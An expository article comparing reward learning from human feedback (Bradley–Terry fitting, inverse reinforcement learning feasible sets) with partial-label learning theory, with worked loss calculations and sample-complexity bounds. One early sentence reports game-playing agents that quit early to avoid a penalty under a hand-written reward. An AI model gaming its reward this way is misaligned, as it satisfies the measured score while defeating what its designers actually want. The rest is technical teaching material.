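# Human feedback as constraints on reward: what partial-label learning theory says about learning values

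## Two ways to read a piece of human feedback

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what a person wants from their actions, such as which of two answers they pick, what example they write, or when they press the stop button. It produces a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome or answer is. A computer can then look for behaviour that scores highly. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the original ChatGPT.

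A learner can read a piece of feedback in two ways. On the exact-target reading, the feedback is a measurement, possibly noisy, of a value or distribution that the model should reproduce. On the constraint reading, the feedback only rules out some reward functions. Nearly all current practice follows the exact-target reading. The constraint reading has a smaller literature in reward learning, but it resembles partial-label learning, a well-developed field in which each training example has a set of candidate labels, exactly one of which is true. It is an open question which reading gets a machine closer to what the person wants, and the answer depends partly on how we define "closer".

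### Rewards, comparisons and demonstrations

People learn reward functions because they are bad at writing them by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving. A driver trades off the distance to the car in front, the distance to the kerb and to pedestrians, speed, and a mild dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive but did not believe they could state how much weight each factor should get. Hand-written rewards also go wrong in use. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list cases such as game-playing agents that quit early to avoid a penalty.

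The target reward is the unknown reward function that describes what the person wants. It is not a safe assumption that such a function exists. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, points out that preferences drift, depend on how a question is framed, can be circular, and have many dimensions, which a reward model reduces to one number. Both readings need the assumption, so the objection does not favour either of them.

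The two kinds of feedback that matter most here are comparisons and demonstrations. In a comparison, a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. Lambert gives a typical example in *Lecture 1* of the same course. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains how air molecules scatter short wavelengths, the other vaguely mentions "the atmosphere and stuff", and the annotator picks the first. In a demonstration, the person produces the behaviour themselves, by writing the answer or driving the car.

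Comparisons are usually easier to collect than demonstrations, since many people can tell which of two poems is better but few can write a good one. Another weakness of demonstrations, which Kaufmann and colleagues mention, is that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would like a machine to adopt.

### The usual pipeline

To turn comparisons into numbers, most systems rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is the assumption that the chance of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

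P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward difference of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. The reward model is a neural network that outputs r. Engineers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model under which the observed data are most probable. For each comparison, the training program computes the probability the network currently assigns to the person's choice, then adjusts the network to raise that probability.

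This step treats the feedback as an exact target. Suppose many people judge the same pair and 75% of them choose A. The best fit is the reward difference at which the formula yields 0.75, which is ln 3, or about 1.1. A split of 60 to 40 would give a difference of about 0.4. The votes therefore determine both the size and the direction of the reward gap in the fitted model.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this scheme to deep learning. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. One network learned the reward from their choices while another learned to act to maximise it. The contractors had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The paper also corrected the formula by assuming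 a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes choose wrongly even when one clip is far better than the other.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline for learning from human feedback as two steps. Engineers first fit a reward model to preference data, typically with the Bradley–Terry likelihood, assuming that an unknown "ground truth" reward lies behind the data. They then train the language model by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to maximise the fitted reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

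The starting point usually comes from demonstrations. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment, and engineers tune it to maximize the probability of the answers people wrote. This is also maximum likelihood, and its target is a distribution over answers. If half the demonstrators answer a question one way and half another, the best-fitting model answers each way half the time.

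By 2026 this pipeline was one stage in a longer process. Lambert lists instruction tuning on demonstrations, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which gets most of the added computing power. AI models now produce much of the comparison data instead of people. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. The underlying statistical method has changed much less. Lambert reports that almost everyone still reduces preference data to chosen-and-rejected pairs and trains on the Bradley–Terry loss.

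### Feedback as a constraint

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the constraint reading an exact form. Write r* for the target reward. A piece of feedback f counts as feedback only if one can translate it into the claim

r* lies in R_f

where R_f is some set of reward functions. To combine several pieces, the learner intersects their sets. The result is the feasible set: all reward functions compatible with every piece of feedback received so far. More feedback can shrink the feasible set or leave it as it was, and can never enlarge it. If even unlimited feedback leaves several reward functions standing, the target reward is only partially identifiable.

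The three most common sets can be written briefly with the following notation. Let G(x; r) be the total reward of an outcome x under r, let J(π; r) be the average total reward under r of a policy π (a way of behaving), and let J*(r) be the highest average that any policy can reach under r.

| Feedback | What the learner takes as true | R_f |
|---|---|---|
| Hard preference | A is at least as good as B | all r with G(A; r) ≥ G(B; r) |
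| Optimal demonstrator | nobody could do better than π | all r with J(π; r) = J*(r) |
| Demonstrator within t of optimal | π falls short of the best by at most t | all r with J(π; r) ≥ J*(r) − t |

A learner that makes a weaker assumption about how close the demonstrator is to optimal keeps more candidate reward functions. For example, the demonstrator might earn 8 points under a candidate for which the best possible policy earns 9. The learner must reject this candidate if it assumes the demonstrator is optimal, but can keep it if it assumes only that the demonstrator is within t = 1 of optimal.

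The optimal-demonstrator row is the oldest. Ng and Russell began *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Recent work has focused on the row with t, since real demonstrators are rarely perfect. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a separate declared shortfall and intersect the resulting sets. They object that maximum likelihood tends to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, whether or not it is good. They prove that adding a demonstrator strictly shrinks the feasible set if the new demonstrator spends enough of their time in situations nobody has shown before and their declared shortfall is small enough. But if a demonstrator is worse than declared, the intersection can exclude the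 target reward, and no later feedback will restore it.

Constraints can also be too weak. A reward function that gives every outcome the same score makes every demonstrator optimal, so no demonstration can rule it out, but it is useless for choosing between outcomes. Kim and colleagues have to add conditions to exclude such functions. Another difficulty is computational. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently when the number of possible situations is large, even if the reward is a simple weighted sum of known features. They replace the yes-or-no test of membership with a score that measures how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal under a given reward function.

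Jeon and colleagues' *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives both readings of each type of feedback, a constraint and a probability formula, and treats the constraint as a simplification of the formula. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) has a similar list of constraints for six types, including ratings and corrections. The two readings are linked by a number β, which measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward difference is multiplied by β. If A is better by 0.1, a person with β = 1 chooses A about 52% of the time, with β = 10 about 73%, and with β = 100 almost always. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops alike by letting β grow without bound, which reduces each of them to a linear inequality on the weights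 in the reward.

One can also write the exact-target reading as a constraint, as Lazzati and Metelli do for the Bradley–Terry model with a known choice frequency q. The set then contains only the reward functions whose difference between A and B yields exactly q. Because this constraint is an equation rather than an inequality like a hard preference, the set is far thinner. That helps the learner a lot if the Bradley–Terry assumption is true, but could do serious harm if it is false.

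Hard inequalities have a different weakness, which appears when people disagree. If ninety people prefer A and ten prefer B, and the learner accepts all hundred statements as true of one target reward, the only reward functions that remain are those that score A and B equally. The Bradley–Terry model can fit the same votes without forcing a tie.

### The running example

A small case makes the sets easy to see. Let an answer to some question have an accuracy score and a brevity score, each between 0 and 1, and let its reward be

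r = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × brevity

The person's weight w is between 0 and 1, but the learner does not know its value. The reward class, which is the set of reward functions the learner considers at the start, is therefore a line segment with one reward function for each value of w. Abbeel and Ng also wrote their reward as a weighted sum of features, but they used more features.

Answer A is accurate and long-winded, with scores (0.9, 0.2). Answer B is less accurate and much shorter, with scores (0.5, 0.8). Their rewards are

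r(A) = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w

r(B) = 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.3w

and the difference r(A) − r(B) is w − 0.6. The person prefers A to B. On the constraint reading this means that w is above 0.6, and it means nothing else: 0.61 and 0.99 are equally good candidates.

### Two meanings of "more faithful"

Saying that one method learns a person's values more faithfully than another means either that its learned reward is closer to the target reward or that the resulting behaviour scores better under the target reward. Lazzati and Metelli treat these as different uses of the same feedback. When the goal is to learn a reward, the loss is the distance between the learned reward and the target. When the goal is to act, the loss is how far the chosen behaviour's score falls below the best available score, both measured under the target reward.

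The two losses can disagree. Suppose the person's true weight is 0.7, and one method estimates 0.55 and another 0.95. The first estimate is closer, off by 0.15 rather than 0.25. But a system that uses 0.55 picks answer B, because 0.55 is below 0.6, the weight at which the two answers tie, and B is worth 0.59 to this person while A is worth 0.69. A system that uses 0.95 picks A. With a different pair of answers that tie at 0.8, 0.55 leads to the right choice and 0.95 to the wrong one. A method can therefore choose well between the current answers with a badly wrong reward, then choose badly when the answers change. This is the main reason to care about the reward itself and not only about behaviour.

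Abbeel and Ng proved that, in general, a learner can behave well without finding the right reward. They total each feature over a task, and a policy's value is the weighted sum of its average totals. If the learner's average totals match the expert's to within ε, its value is within ε of the expert's under every admissible set of weights, including the true one. Their algorithm guesses weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is at most ε. It may never find the expert's reward function. In the running example, a system whose answers match the person's own in average accuracy and brevity would please the person as much as their own answers do, whether w is 0.1 or 0.9, without having learned anything about w. However, the guarantee is relative to the expert, so a learner that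 matches a mediocre expert may be mediocre too.

A good reward can also produce poor behaviour. Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. Razin and colleagues show that even an accurate reward model trains a language model very slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the language model is likely to produce. They prove, for a simplified language model in which every possible answer has its own adjustable score, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower to improve the true reward than one that gets nearly every pair wrong. In their experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes gave better results than training on the ground-truth reward, because the proxy spread its scores further apart.

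## Learning from a set of candidate labels

In the running example, the person's preference for answer A is consistent with every weight above 0.6, and one of those weights is the person's own. Partial-label learning deals with the same situation in classification, the task of assigning a label to an input such as a photograph. The learner gets many examples, each with a set of candidate labels that contains the one true label, and has to build a classifier that predicts the true label of new inputs. Some papers call this superset learning or ambiguous-label learning.

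A common application is identifying people in photographs. If a news photograph shows two people and the caption names both, each face has two candidate names. Cabannes, Rudi and Bach (2020), in *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss*, give the example of an annotator who labels an Arum lily just "flower", which saves the effort of finding the exact species.

Several other tasks look similar:

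| Task | Labels on each training example | What the learner assumes | What it must predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | one | the label may be wrong | the true label |
| Partial labels | several | exactly one is true | the true label |
| Multi-label | several | all are true | all the true labels |
| Partial multi-label | several | at least one is true | all the true labels |
| Disjunctive supervision | several | each is acceptable | any acceptable label |

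Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* that partial labels and disjunctive supervision can have identical training data. Suppose the data list three paths between two places in dangerous country. With partial labels, only one path is safe and the model has to find it, whereas with disjunctive supervision all three are safe and the model can choose any of them. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the list was made.

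Hüllermeier (2013), in *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations*, drew a related distinction. An interval may describe a day's sunshine better than any precise number, and a model of sunshine should then predict intervals. But often a set only records someone's incomplete knowledge of one precise value. There is then little point in reproducing the set, and the learner should try to work out which member is true. Hüllermeier calls this data disambiguation.

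A learner can disambiguate the candidate labels because it assumes something about the overall pattern the true labels follow. In Hüllermeier's example, the learner fits a straight line to points whose heights are known only to within an interval. If the true relationship is a line, heights within those intervals that fall close to a line are more plausible than heights that scatter widely.

### Three ways to score a prediction

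A classifier typically computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. When the learner knows the true label, the standard loss (cross-entropy) is minus the natural logarithm of that label's probability. There are three main ways to extend this loss to a candidate set.

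Suppose a model gives labels 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an example has the candidate set {2, 3}. Label 1, which the model rates most probable, is certainly wrong. The loss would be −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if label 2 were the only candidate and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if label 3 were. The average loss is the mean of these values, 1.41. The infimum loss, also called the optimistic superset loss, is the smaller value, 1.20. The summed-probability loss adds the candidates' probabilities before taking the logarithm, which gives −ln(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.69.

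Training moves the raw scores against the gradient of the loss. The table shows how far each score moves in a step of size 1:

| Loss | Value | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.41 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Infimum | 1.20 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Summed probability | 0.69 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

All three losses push label 1 down equally and differ only in how they affect the candidates, labels 2 and 3. Label 2 starts out 1.5 times as probable as label 3. One step on the average loss reduces this ratio to 1.36, and with more steps the two candidates approach 50% each. The infimum loss raises label 2, the more probable candidate, and pushes label 3 down, so the ratio jumps to 3.7. The summed-probability loss raises both candidates in proportion to their current probabilities, so the ratio grows more slowly, to 1.66.

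Another loss, the supremum loss, takes the largest of the candidates' losses (1.61 here). It fails because a model can lower it only by fitting every candidate at once, including the false ones.

### What each loss assumes

Cabannes and colleagues show that using the average loss amounts to drawing one label at random from each candidate set and training as if it were true. This relies on false candidates varying from example to example and cancelling out, and it can fail badly when they don't. In one of their simulations, a sensor reports that a number's size is between 1 and 2 but usually loses its sign. When the sign is lost, the candidates run from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. Averaging pulls the prediction towards the centre, zero, which every candidate set excludes.

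Averaging can also fail when some mistakes are worse than others. A three-label example from the same paper can be read as shirt sizes. The true size is large. Confusing neighbouring sizes gives a loss of 1, and confusing small with large gives a loss of 2. The candidate set contains all three sizes five times in eight, and the sets {large}, {medium, large} and {small, large} each appear one time in eight. Large is in every set, so predicting it gives an infimum loss of zero. But its average loss is 0.81 and medium's is 0.73, so a learner that minimises the average loss picks medium. A learner that minimises the supremum loss also picks medium.

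Averaging cross-entropy over the candidate labels causes another problem, because cross-entropy grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. A model that correctly gives label 2 a probability of 0.99 and label 3 a probability of 0.01 has an average loss of 2.31, while a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of only 0.69. *On the Robustness of Average Losses for Partial-Label Learning* (Lv et al., 2021) proves that averaging is robust under mild assumptions if the underlying loss has an upper limit, but may not be robust with cross-entropy.

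The summed-probability loss can be derived by maximum likelihood. *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020) assumes that the candidate set never includes every label, and that all other sets containing the true label are equally likely. With three labels, a true label of 2 produces {2}, {1, 2} or {2, 3} with probability 1/3 each. The probability of observing {2, 3} is therefore a third of the combined probability of labels 2 and 3. The negative log-likelihood is then the summed-probability loss plus a constant.

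Real candidate sets rarely arise this way. If the true label is "dog", an annotator is more likely to add "cat" than "truck", as *Leveraged Weighted Loss for Partial Label Learning* (2021) observes. In *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning*, changing how the candidate sets were generated lowered the summed-probability method's accuracy from 76% to 56% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

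The derivation also works under a weaker assumption. *Learning with Proper Partial Labels* (Wu, Lv and Sugiyama, 2021) defines a broader class of candidate sets that covers many earlier settings. One such condition, also used in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is that the probability of a set may depend on the input and the set, but not on which member is the true label. "Dog or cat" can then be far more common than "dog or truck". The condition fails if annotators write "dog or fox" whenever they see a fox, but just "dog" when they see a dog. The set "dog or fox" is then strong evidence for a fox, which the summed-probability loss ignores.

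The infimum loss needs no model of how annotators choose their sets, but it relies on the true label being a predictable function of the input. Many distributions of true labels are compatible with a given collection of candidate sets, and Cabannes and colleagues show that minimising the infimum loss amounts to choosing the distribution whose labels a classifier can predict with the least error. Cabannes calls this perspective "optimistic" in his thesis, *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Active Labeling* (2022). If similar inputs have different true labels, the optimism is unwarranted, and the learner will infer labels that are more predictable than the true ones.

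The infimum loss is also the closest of the three losses to treating human feedback as constraints on reward. If the underlying loss counts errors, the infimum loss is zero when the prediction is in the candidate set and one when it is not. A classifier with zero total loss is compatible with every candidate set, just as a reward function in the feasible set is compatible with every piece of feedback. Cabannes and colleagues also treat partial preferences as candidate sets. If a user ranks item 1 above item 3 in a list of three, the candidate set is the three of the six possible orderings that agree with that preference.

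They tested this on simulated rankings of ten items, deleting pairwise comparisons more often when the two items had very different scores. Up to about half the maximum corruption they considered, the remaining comparisons usually implied the missing ones. Beyond that, the infimum loss clearly beat averaging. In classification, the two methods did equally well when false candidates were spread evenly over the labels, and the infimum loss did better only when they were spread unevenly.

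### Progressive identification

The infimum loss is hard to minimise with a neural network. An untrained network's favourite candidate is close to arbitrary, but the loss backs it at once. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning*, warn that if this early pick is wrong, training may concentrate on it until the end. Their algorithm, PRODEN, replaces the hard choice with weights that shift gradually:

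1. Give the candidates of each example equal weights, and all other labels a weight of zero. For {2, 3}, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5.
2. Take a small batch of examples. Compute the cross-entropy for each candidate, multiply by its weight, and add up.
3. Set each candidate's new weight to its current probability divided by the total probability of the candidates. In the worked case these are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.
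4. Adjust the network to lower the loss from step 2, and move on to the next batch. The new weights apply when training returns to the example on the next pass through the data.

The model uses other examples to distinguish between the candidates. Suppose label 3 is true, and similar photographs have the candidate sets {1, 3} and {3}. Label 3 is the only label in every set, so training on those photographs raises its probability here too. If the model's probabilities on the next pass are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for labels 1, 2 and 3, the weights change to 0.375 for label 2 and 0.625 for label 3, which corrects the model's initial preference for label 2. Lv and colleagues rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn frequent patterns before they memorise exceptions.

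PRODEN is closely related to the summed-probability loss. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its step raises label 2 by 0.3 and label 3 by 0.2, as in the last row of the table. The gradients differ only because PRODEN uses weights from the previous pass.

Lv and colleagues compared PRODEN with several variants. One kept the candidate labels' weights equal throughout training, and another gave all the weight to the candidate with the highest current score at every step. Both were less accurate than PRODEN. A third trained for 100 passes between weight updates, which gave the network time to fit the uninformative early weights. On a small dataset called Synthetic Control, where each false label had a 70% chance of being in the candidate set, this third variant reached 48% accuracy, compared with 95% for PRODEN.

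### How early mistakes reinforce themselves

Gradual weights reduce the danger of a wrong early pick but do not remove it. Training raises a candidate's probability more strongly when that probability is already higher. Zombori and colleagues prove that for a one-layer softmax classifier trained on a single example, training with the summed-probability loss eventually gives all the probability to whichever candidate started with the highest probability. Training on other examples can counteract this, but doesn't always.

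Their demonstration uses one input with two candidate sets, {A, B} and {A, C}. Only A is in both, but the experimenters first trained the network towards B and C. With three possible labels, the network still learned A with the summed-probability loss. With ten labels, it failed to learn A in 6 of 30 trials, and with a hundred, it failed in all ten trials.

To fix this, Zombori and colleagues propose the Libra loss, which adds the logarithm of the non-candidates' total probability to the average loss. In the worked case, a step on this loss raises labels 2 and 3 by 0.5 each, and their ratio stays at 1.5. The candidate set then affects only the total probability of the candidates, and any preference among them has to come from other examples. The Libra loss reliably found A in the same test. The ratios are guaranteed to stay exactly fixed only in one-layer classifiers, but Zombori and colleagues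 found that they stayed approximately fixed in deeper networks.

Another precaution is to delay deleting candidates. POP, the method in *Progressive Purification for Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning* (2022), trains on the full candidate sets for a warm-up period and only then starts deleting candidates that the classifier confidently rejects. The paper proves that this can gradually expand a small region where the classifier is reliable. However, confident errors are still a risk. In *From Ambiguity to Action*, Pan, Tang and Gao (2026) criticize weighting methods for partial multi-label data because false candidates with high scores can misdirect later training.

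### How much machinery is necessary?

By 2020 the field had many elaborate disambiguation methods, and Seo and Huh (2020), in *On the Power of Deep but Naive Partial Label Learning*, asked whether their complexity was justified. They trained a small neural network with one simple loss and no explicit disambiguation on four real datasets of faces and objects. Its average rank was 1.5, the best of twelve methods, while PRODEN's was 4.25.

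Seo and Huh presented this as a success for averaging, but they used the summed-probability loss, which they described as almost identical to the average loss. The two losses are quite different (0.69 and 1.41 in the worked case), and the summed-probability loss does disambiguate, because it favours the leading candidate at every step. Their result therefore shows that a network can learn without a separate disambiguation procedure, but not that treating all candidates equally works.

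The rankings were also less reliable than they looked. Wang and colleagues found that two later papers ranked the same algorithms differently on two of the datasets Seo and Huh had used. They also criticise the common practice of tuning algorithms on examples with known true labels, which are unavailable by definition in this problem. Their 2025 benchmark compares 27 algorithms and tunes them without true labels, for instance by counting how often a prediction falls inside the candidate set.

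Wang and colleagues also collected more realistic data. They asked ten online workers to label each of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and allowed them to tick several labels. One version of the dataset pools all the labels that the ten workers chose for an image. The other keeps only the largest set that any one worker gave, which leaves out the true label more often. The table gives accuracy in percent for one of the two network types they tried:

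| Method | Pooled sets | Largest single set |
|---|---|---|
| PRODEN (2020) | 86.0 | 75.0 |
| Summed probability (2020) | 80.7 | 71.8 |
| Average, bounded loss (MAE, 2024) | 55.1 | 55.6 |
| Average, bounded loss (GCE, 2024) | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| DIRK (2024) | 85.9 | 80.3 |

On the pooled sets, PRODEN did as well as DIRK, a much more complicated method. DIRK was five points better on the less reliable sets, but with the other type of network it did worse than PRODEN on both versions of the sets. No algorithm was best in every comparison. Seo and Huh were therefore right that simple methods are competitive, although their own loss scored three to five points below PRODEN on these images.

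The averaging results test the theory in *On the Robustness of Average Losses for Partial-Label Learning*. MAE and GCE are both bounded, so both should be robust, but MAE was among the weakest methods in the benchmark. GCE did better, and with the second type of network it had the highest accuracy on the less reliable sets, 73.3% against PRODEN's 72.7%. A robustness guarantee evidently helps more when the candidate sets are wrong, but it does not ensure that a network will train well.

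### From sets of labels to sets of distributions

A candidate set lists possible labels but doesn't show how likely each one is. A probability distribution does, but it may imply more knowledge than the annotator has. An annotator who gives two labels 50% each may know that they are equally common, or may have no idea. *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (Lienen and Hüllermeier, 2021) avoids this problem by labelling each example with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that should contain the true one. Its labels take the form "label y has a probability of at least 1 − α". This is an ordinary label when α = 0, and when α = 1 the set contains every distribution, which expresses complete ignorance.

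The infimum loss applies unchanged to sets of distributions. The learner compares its prediction with the most favourable distribution in the set, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the label is "at least 70% cat", a prediction of 80% cat is in the set and has zero loss, however the model divides the other 20%. If the model predicts 50% cat, 30% dog and 20% fox, the nearest permitted distribution is 70%, 18% and 12%, and the loss is 0.08. An exact target of 70% cat, 15% dog and 15% fox would also penalise a prediction of 80%, 10% and 10%, by about 0.03.

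Credal sets also clarify how the earlier losses are related. One can read the candidate set {2, 3} as the set of all distributions that give label 1 zero probability. For the model with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the nearest of these distributions gives label 2 a probability of 0.6 and label 3 a probability of 0.4, which are PRODEN's weights. Its divergence from the model's distribution is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, which is the summed-probability loss. The summed-probability loss is therefore an infimum loss that allows the most favourable answer to be a mixture of candidates.

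Lienen and Hüllermeier used credal labels for self-training, where a model labels new images itself and then learns from those labels. Self-training has the same weakness as progressive identification, because the model's own errors become training data. The usual defence is to discard images that the model labels with low confidence. Credal labels let the model use every image from the start, because the set is wide when confidence is low and narrows as confidence grows. They report that this method matches or exceeds the accuracy of existing methods, especially when few human labels are available, and takes much less time to train.

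*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) builds credal labels from human votes. If 70 annotators choose "cat", 20 "dog" and 10 "fox", the credal label sets a minimum probability of 70% for "cat" and allows any split of the remaining 30% among the classes. The model can still match the original vote shares, but it no longer has to.

The same construction would loosen the exact targets set by comparisons. When 75% of people prefer answer A, the Bradley–Terry fit requires a reward difference of exactly 1.1, while a credal label would require at least 1.1. The credal label would allow larger differences but still rule out smaller ones. If 65% of the whole population prefers A and a small panel happens to split 75 to 25, the credal label excludes the true share, as the exact target does.

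## When candidate sets are enough to find the true label

If every photograph of a dog or a fox has the candidate set {dog, fox}, no loss function can teach a network which animal is which. We can rule this out by limiting how often a wrong label appears beside a true one, or by knowing something about how annotators choose their sets.

### The ambiguity degree

Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, introduced the ambiguity degree, γ. It is the largest probability with which one particular wrong label accompanies a true label in the candidate set. For an input x with true label y, a wrong label ℓ and a candidate set S,

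γ = the largest value of P(ℓ is in S, given x and y), over all x, all y and all ℓ ≠ y

Suppose annotators add "dog" to 40% of the sets for foxes and "fox" to 10% of the sets for dogs, at the same rate for every photograph, and add no other wrong label more than 40% of the time. Then γ is 0.4. If γ is 0, every set contains only the true label, which is ordinary supervised learning. The small-ambiguity condition requires γ to be below 1, so every wrong label is sometimes missing from the set.

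γ depends on the worst pair of labels and has little to do with how large the sets are. With ten labels, if a coin toss decides whether to include each wrong one, the average set has 5.5 labels and γ is 0.5. If every set has a single label except those for foxes, which are always {dog, fox}, the sets are tiny and γ is 1.

### Elimination in a finite class

The simplest guarantee is for a learner that chooses from a finite list H of classifiers. The guarantee assumes the realizable case, in which some classifier in H predicts the true label of every input. The agnostic case drops this assumption. The learner discards every classifier that predicts a label outside the candidate set for at least one training example, and returns one of the remaining classifiers.

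How many examples does the learner need before the surviving hypothesis is probably good? Let ε be the error rate we are willing to accept and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it.

1. Take a classifier h that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. When h is wrong, it predicts one particular wrong label, and that label is in the candidate set with probability at most γ. The set therefore contradicts a wrong prediction with probability at least 1 − γ.
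2. One random example thus eliminates h with probability at least (1 − γ)ε.
3. The probability that h survives n independent examples is at most (1 − (1 − γ)ε)ⁿ, which is no more than exp(−(1 − γ)εn).
4. H contains at most |H| such classifiers, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H| exp(−(1 − γ)εn).

This last quantity is at most δ when

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ((1 − γ)ε)

No example contradicts the perfect classifier, so there is always a survivor. With 1,000 classifiers and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

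| γ | Examples sufficient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 199 |
| 0.5 | 397 |
| 0.9 | 1,981 |
| 0.99 | 19,807 |

Ambiguity multiplies the amount of data needed by 1/(1 − γ), which is a modest increase unless γ is close to 1. The size of the class matters much less. At γ = 0.5, going from a thousand classifiers to a million raises the number of examples needed from 397 to 673. The same elimination works on a list of reward functions, with comparisons in place of candidate sets.

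The learner can eliminate classifiers without knowing γ, but it needs γ to know when it has seen enough examples. It cannot measure γ from the candidate sets alone, because that requires true labels.

Lv and colleagues prove a related result for the infimum loss with cross-entropy. With unlimited data, minimising this loss gives the same classifier as training on the true labels, provided γ is below 1 and each input has only one possible true label.

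### Infinite classes

Most classifiers have adjustable numerical parameters, so |H| is infinite and the formula is useless. Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, replace ln|H| with the Natarajan dimension d, a measure of how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which one can name two different labels per input and then find, for every way of choosing between the two, a classifier in H that makes exactly those choices. With L labels, and still in the realizable case, their theorem guarantees an error below ε with probability 1 − δ if n is greater than

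(4/(θε)) × [d(ln 4d + 2 ln L + ln(1/(θε))) + ln(1/δ) + 1], where θ = ln(2/(1 + γ))

The form of θ comes from the proof, which pairs each training example with a fresh test example and swaps the members of each pair at random. Suppose the classifier gets exactly one example in a pair wrong. If that example lands in the training set, the classifier stays consistent with the training data only if its wrong label is in the example's candidate set, which happens with probability at most γ. If the example lands in the test set, it can't rule the classifier out, so the probability is 1. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall probability is at most (1 + γ)/2, and θ is minus the logarithm of this bound.

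When γ is 0, the theorem gives the known bound for ordinary classification with several labels. When γ is close to 1, θ is about (1 − γ)/2, so the bound grows with ambiguity in much the same way as in the finite case. For d = 10, L = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 14,000 examples at γ = 0, 36,000 at γ = 0.5 and 229,000 at γ = 0.9.

These are worst-case numbers, and neural networks often do far better. Seo and Huh trained networks with roughly 100,000 parameters on roughly 10,000 examples, too few for the theorem to give any guarantee. Even so, the gap between the networks' true error and their rate of contradictions in training shrank as the training set grew. Seo and Huh suggest that the usual training method favours simple functions, whereas a classifier that fits the candidate sets with wrong labels must be complex because it has to memorise individual examples. This is plausible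 if the wrong labels are haphazard, but a preference for simplicity does not prevent systematic errors that follow a simple rule, such as calling every fox a dog.

### Learning when γ is 1

The small-ambiguity condition is sufficient but not necessary. Liu and Dietterich give the example of a true label that always comes with the same wrong label. Here γ is 1, but the learner can still succeed if no classifier in H confuses those two labels.

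Their more general condition compares how often candidate sets contradict each imperfect classifier in H with how often that classifier is wrong. Let η be the smallest ratio of the first rate to the second (or the greatest lower bound of the ratios, if there is no smallest one). Elimination works if η is above 0 and the Natarajan dimension is finite. η is always at least 1 − γ. It can be much larger because a classifier that makes undetectable mistakes on some inputs may make detectable ones elsewhere.

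Suppose foxes make up 10% of the photographs and their sets always include "dog", so a classifier that calls foxes dogs is never contradicted on a fox. Suppose also that every such classifier in H calls wolves dogs, that wolves make up 5% of the photographs, and that half of the wolves' sets leave out "dog". Such a classifier is wrong on 15% of photographs and contradicted on 2.5%, a ratio of 1/6. If no other classifier in H has a lower ratio, η is 1/6. Although γ is 1, replacing 1 − γ with η in the finite-class formula gives 1,189 examples.

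Elimination fails if H contains a classifier that is sometimes wrong but never contradicted, since no amount of data will remove it. In a finite class, this is the only way it can fail, because if every imperfect classifier has a ratio above 0, the smallest ratio is also above 0.

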